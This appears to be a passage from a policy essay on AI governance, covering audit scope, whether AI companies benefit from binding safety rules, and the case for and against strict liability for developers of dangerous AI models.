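Other rules cover some of the gaps, including the EU's ban on nudification and California's law on companion chatbots. OpenAI also keeps the subjects apart. Its *Safety* page lists a community safety report with new protections for teenagers on 30 October, almost three weeks before the document on frontier risk. The separation is partly reasonable, because a specialist in network security may know little about depression. But it also means that the strictest checks, with formal reviews and outside assessors on site, apply to dangers that have so far hurt few people, while a family worried about a chatbot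 has to rely on scores the company calculates itself.

Audits can be broader than this. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should examine risks from social effects, such as addiction to AI and self-harm, as well as misuse, unintended behaviour and information security. For example, an embedded assessor could check whether OpenAI's alerts reach parents, which outsiders with test accounts struggled to find out in October.

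### Who gains from mandatory rules

Some of the most vocal calls for binding rules come from the companies that would have to follow them. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to impose safety and security requirements and to strengthen public bodies that test models before release. Amodei has pressed for slower development. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, quoted Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute as wanting the government to be able to block releases that threaten national security.

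One objection is that large companies favour rules because small rivals cannot afford to follow them. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A $10 million review would take 0.1% of annual revenue at a company earning $10 billion a year, but 50% at a start-up earning $20 million.

The charge fits some rules better than others. The main duties in California's act apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so Anthropic, which endorsed the act before it passed, was supporting costs for itself and its largest competitors. The charge would fit better if every new model needed a licence, or if customers came to expect official approval. The open-weight developers who spoke to Fortune feared that a voluntary federal scheme would create that expectation, so avoiding legislation does not remove the problem.

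OpenAI opposed the stricter Californian bill in 2024, and its president, Greg Brockman, later helped fund a political group that campaigns against many state AI laws. A company may honestly want one national rule and still prefer a mild one. Its motives are a reason to read its proposals carefully, but they do not determine whether a particular rule would reduce harm.

The administration believes companies should police themselves. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) argues that the government should work with innovators instead of burdening them, and that America has to stay ahead. Trump said that models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that technical progress had already made an earlier congressional report on AI obsolete. In *The Joint Commitment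 on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the self-regulatory approach in many ways a positive step that left other questions open.

Johnson's point is a good argument against writing detailed tests into a statute, but a weak one against requiring developers to test, report incidents and let someone else check their work, because those duties don't depend on the current technology. Complexity is also a reason to give outsiders more time and access. OpenAI tried policing itself before July 2026, and it went ahead despite warnings from staff.

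### Strict liability

Alex Pascal, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that the risks would fall only with robust legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. The most demanding form of liability is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its activity causes even if it was careful, as a demolition firm does when its explosives damage a neighbour's house. Ordinary negligence law requires victims to show that the company was careless, and families bringing product liability claims against chatbot makers still have to prove a defect.

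In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argued for treating the most dangerous AI work in this way. A developer knows far more about its model than a court does, so it can better judge which precautions are worthwhile. If a release has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion in damage, the expected cost is $20 million. A developer liable for that damage has a reason to spend $5 million on a test that halves the risk, even if no rival runs such a test and no judge would call skipping it careless.

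The incentive fails for the largest disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it has:

expected liability = probability of harm × the smaller of the damage and what the company can pay

A 0.01% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage has an expected cost of $100 million. A company that can pay at most $50 billion would factor in only $5 million of that. Weil's proposed remedies include compulsory insurance and extra damages after near misses, when the company can still pay. However, insurers have little data for setting premiums.

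Opponents also argue that strict liability would discourage useful releases. A developer whose model helps a doctor save lives earns only the subscription fee, but it would have to pay for every death the model caused. It might respond by making the model refuse all medical questions. Developers of open-weight models would be even worse off, because they could not monitor their users or withdraw the model. Some of this caution might be welcome, but strict liability would also favour companies rich enough to insure themselves.

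Strict liability would also not help everyone hurt by chatbots and image generators. A bereaved family would no longer need to prove a defect, but would still have to show that the chatbot contributed to the death. Strict liability would work better for a woman whom Grok had undressed in a photograph, because she can identify the picture and the service that made it, and the service would have a record of the request. xAI would then have a financial reason to block such requests for everyone, though it would probably block some harmless beach photographs too.
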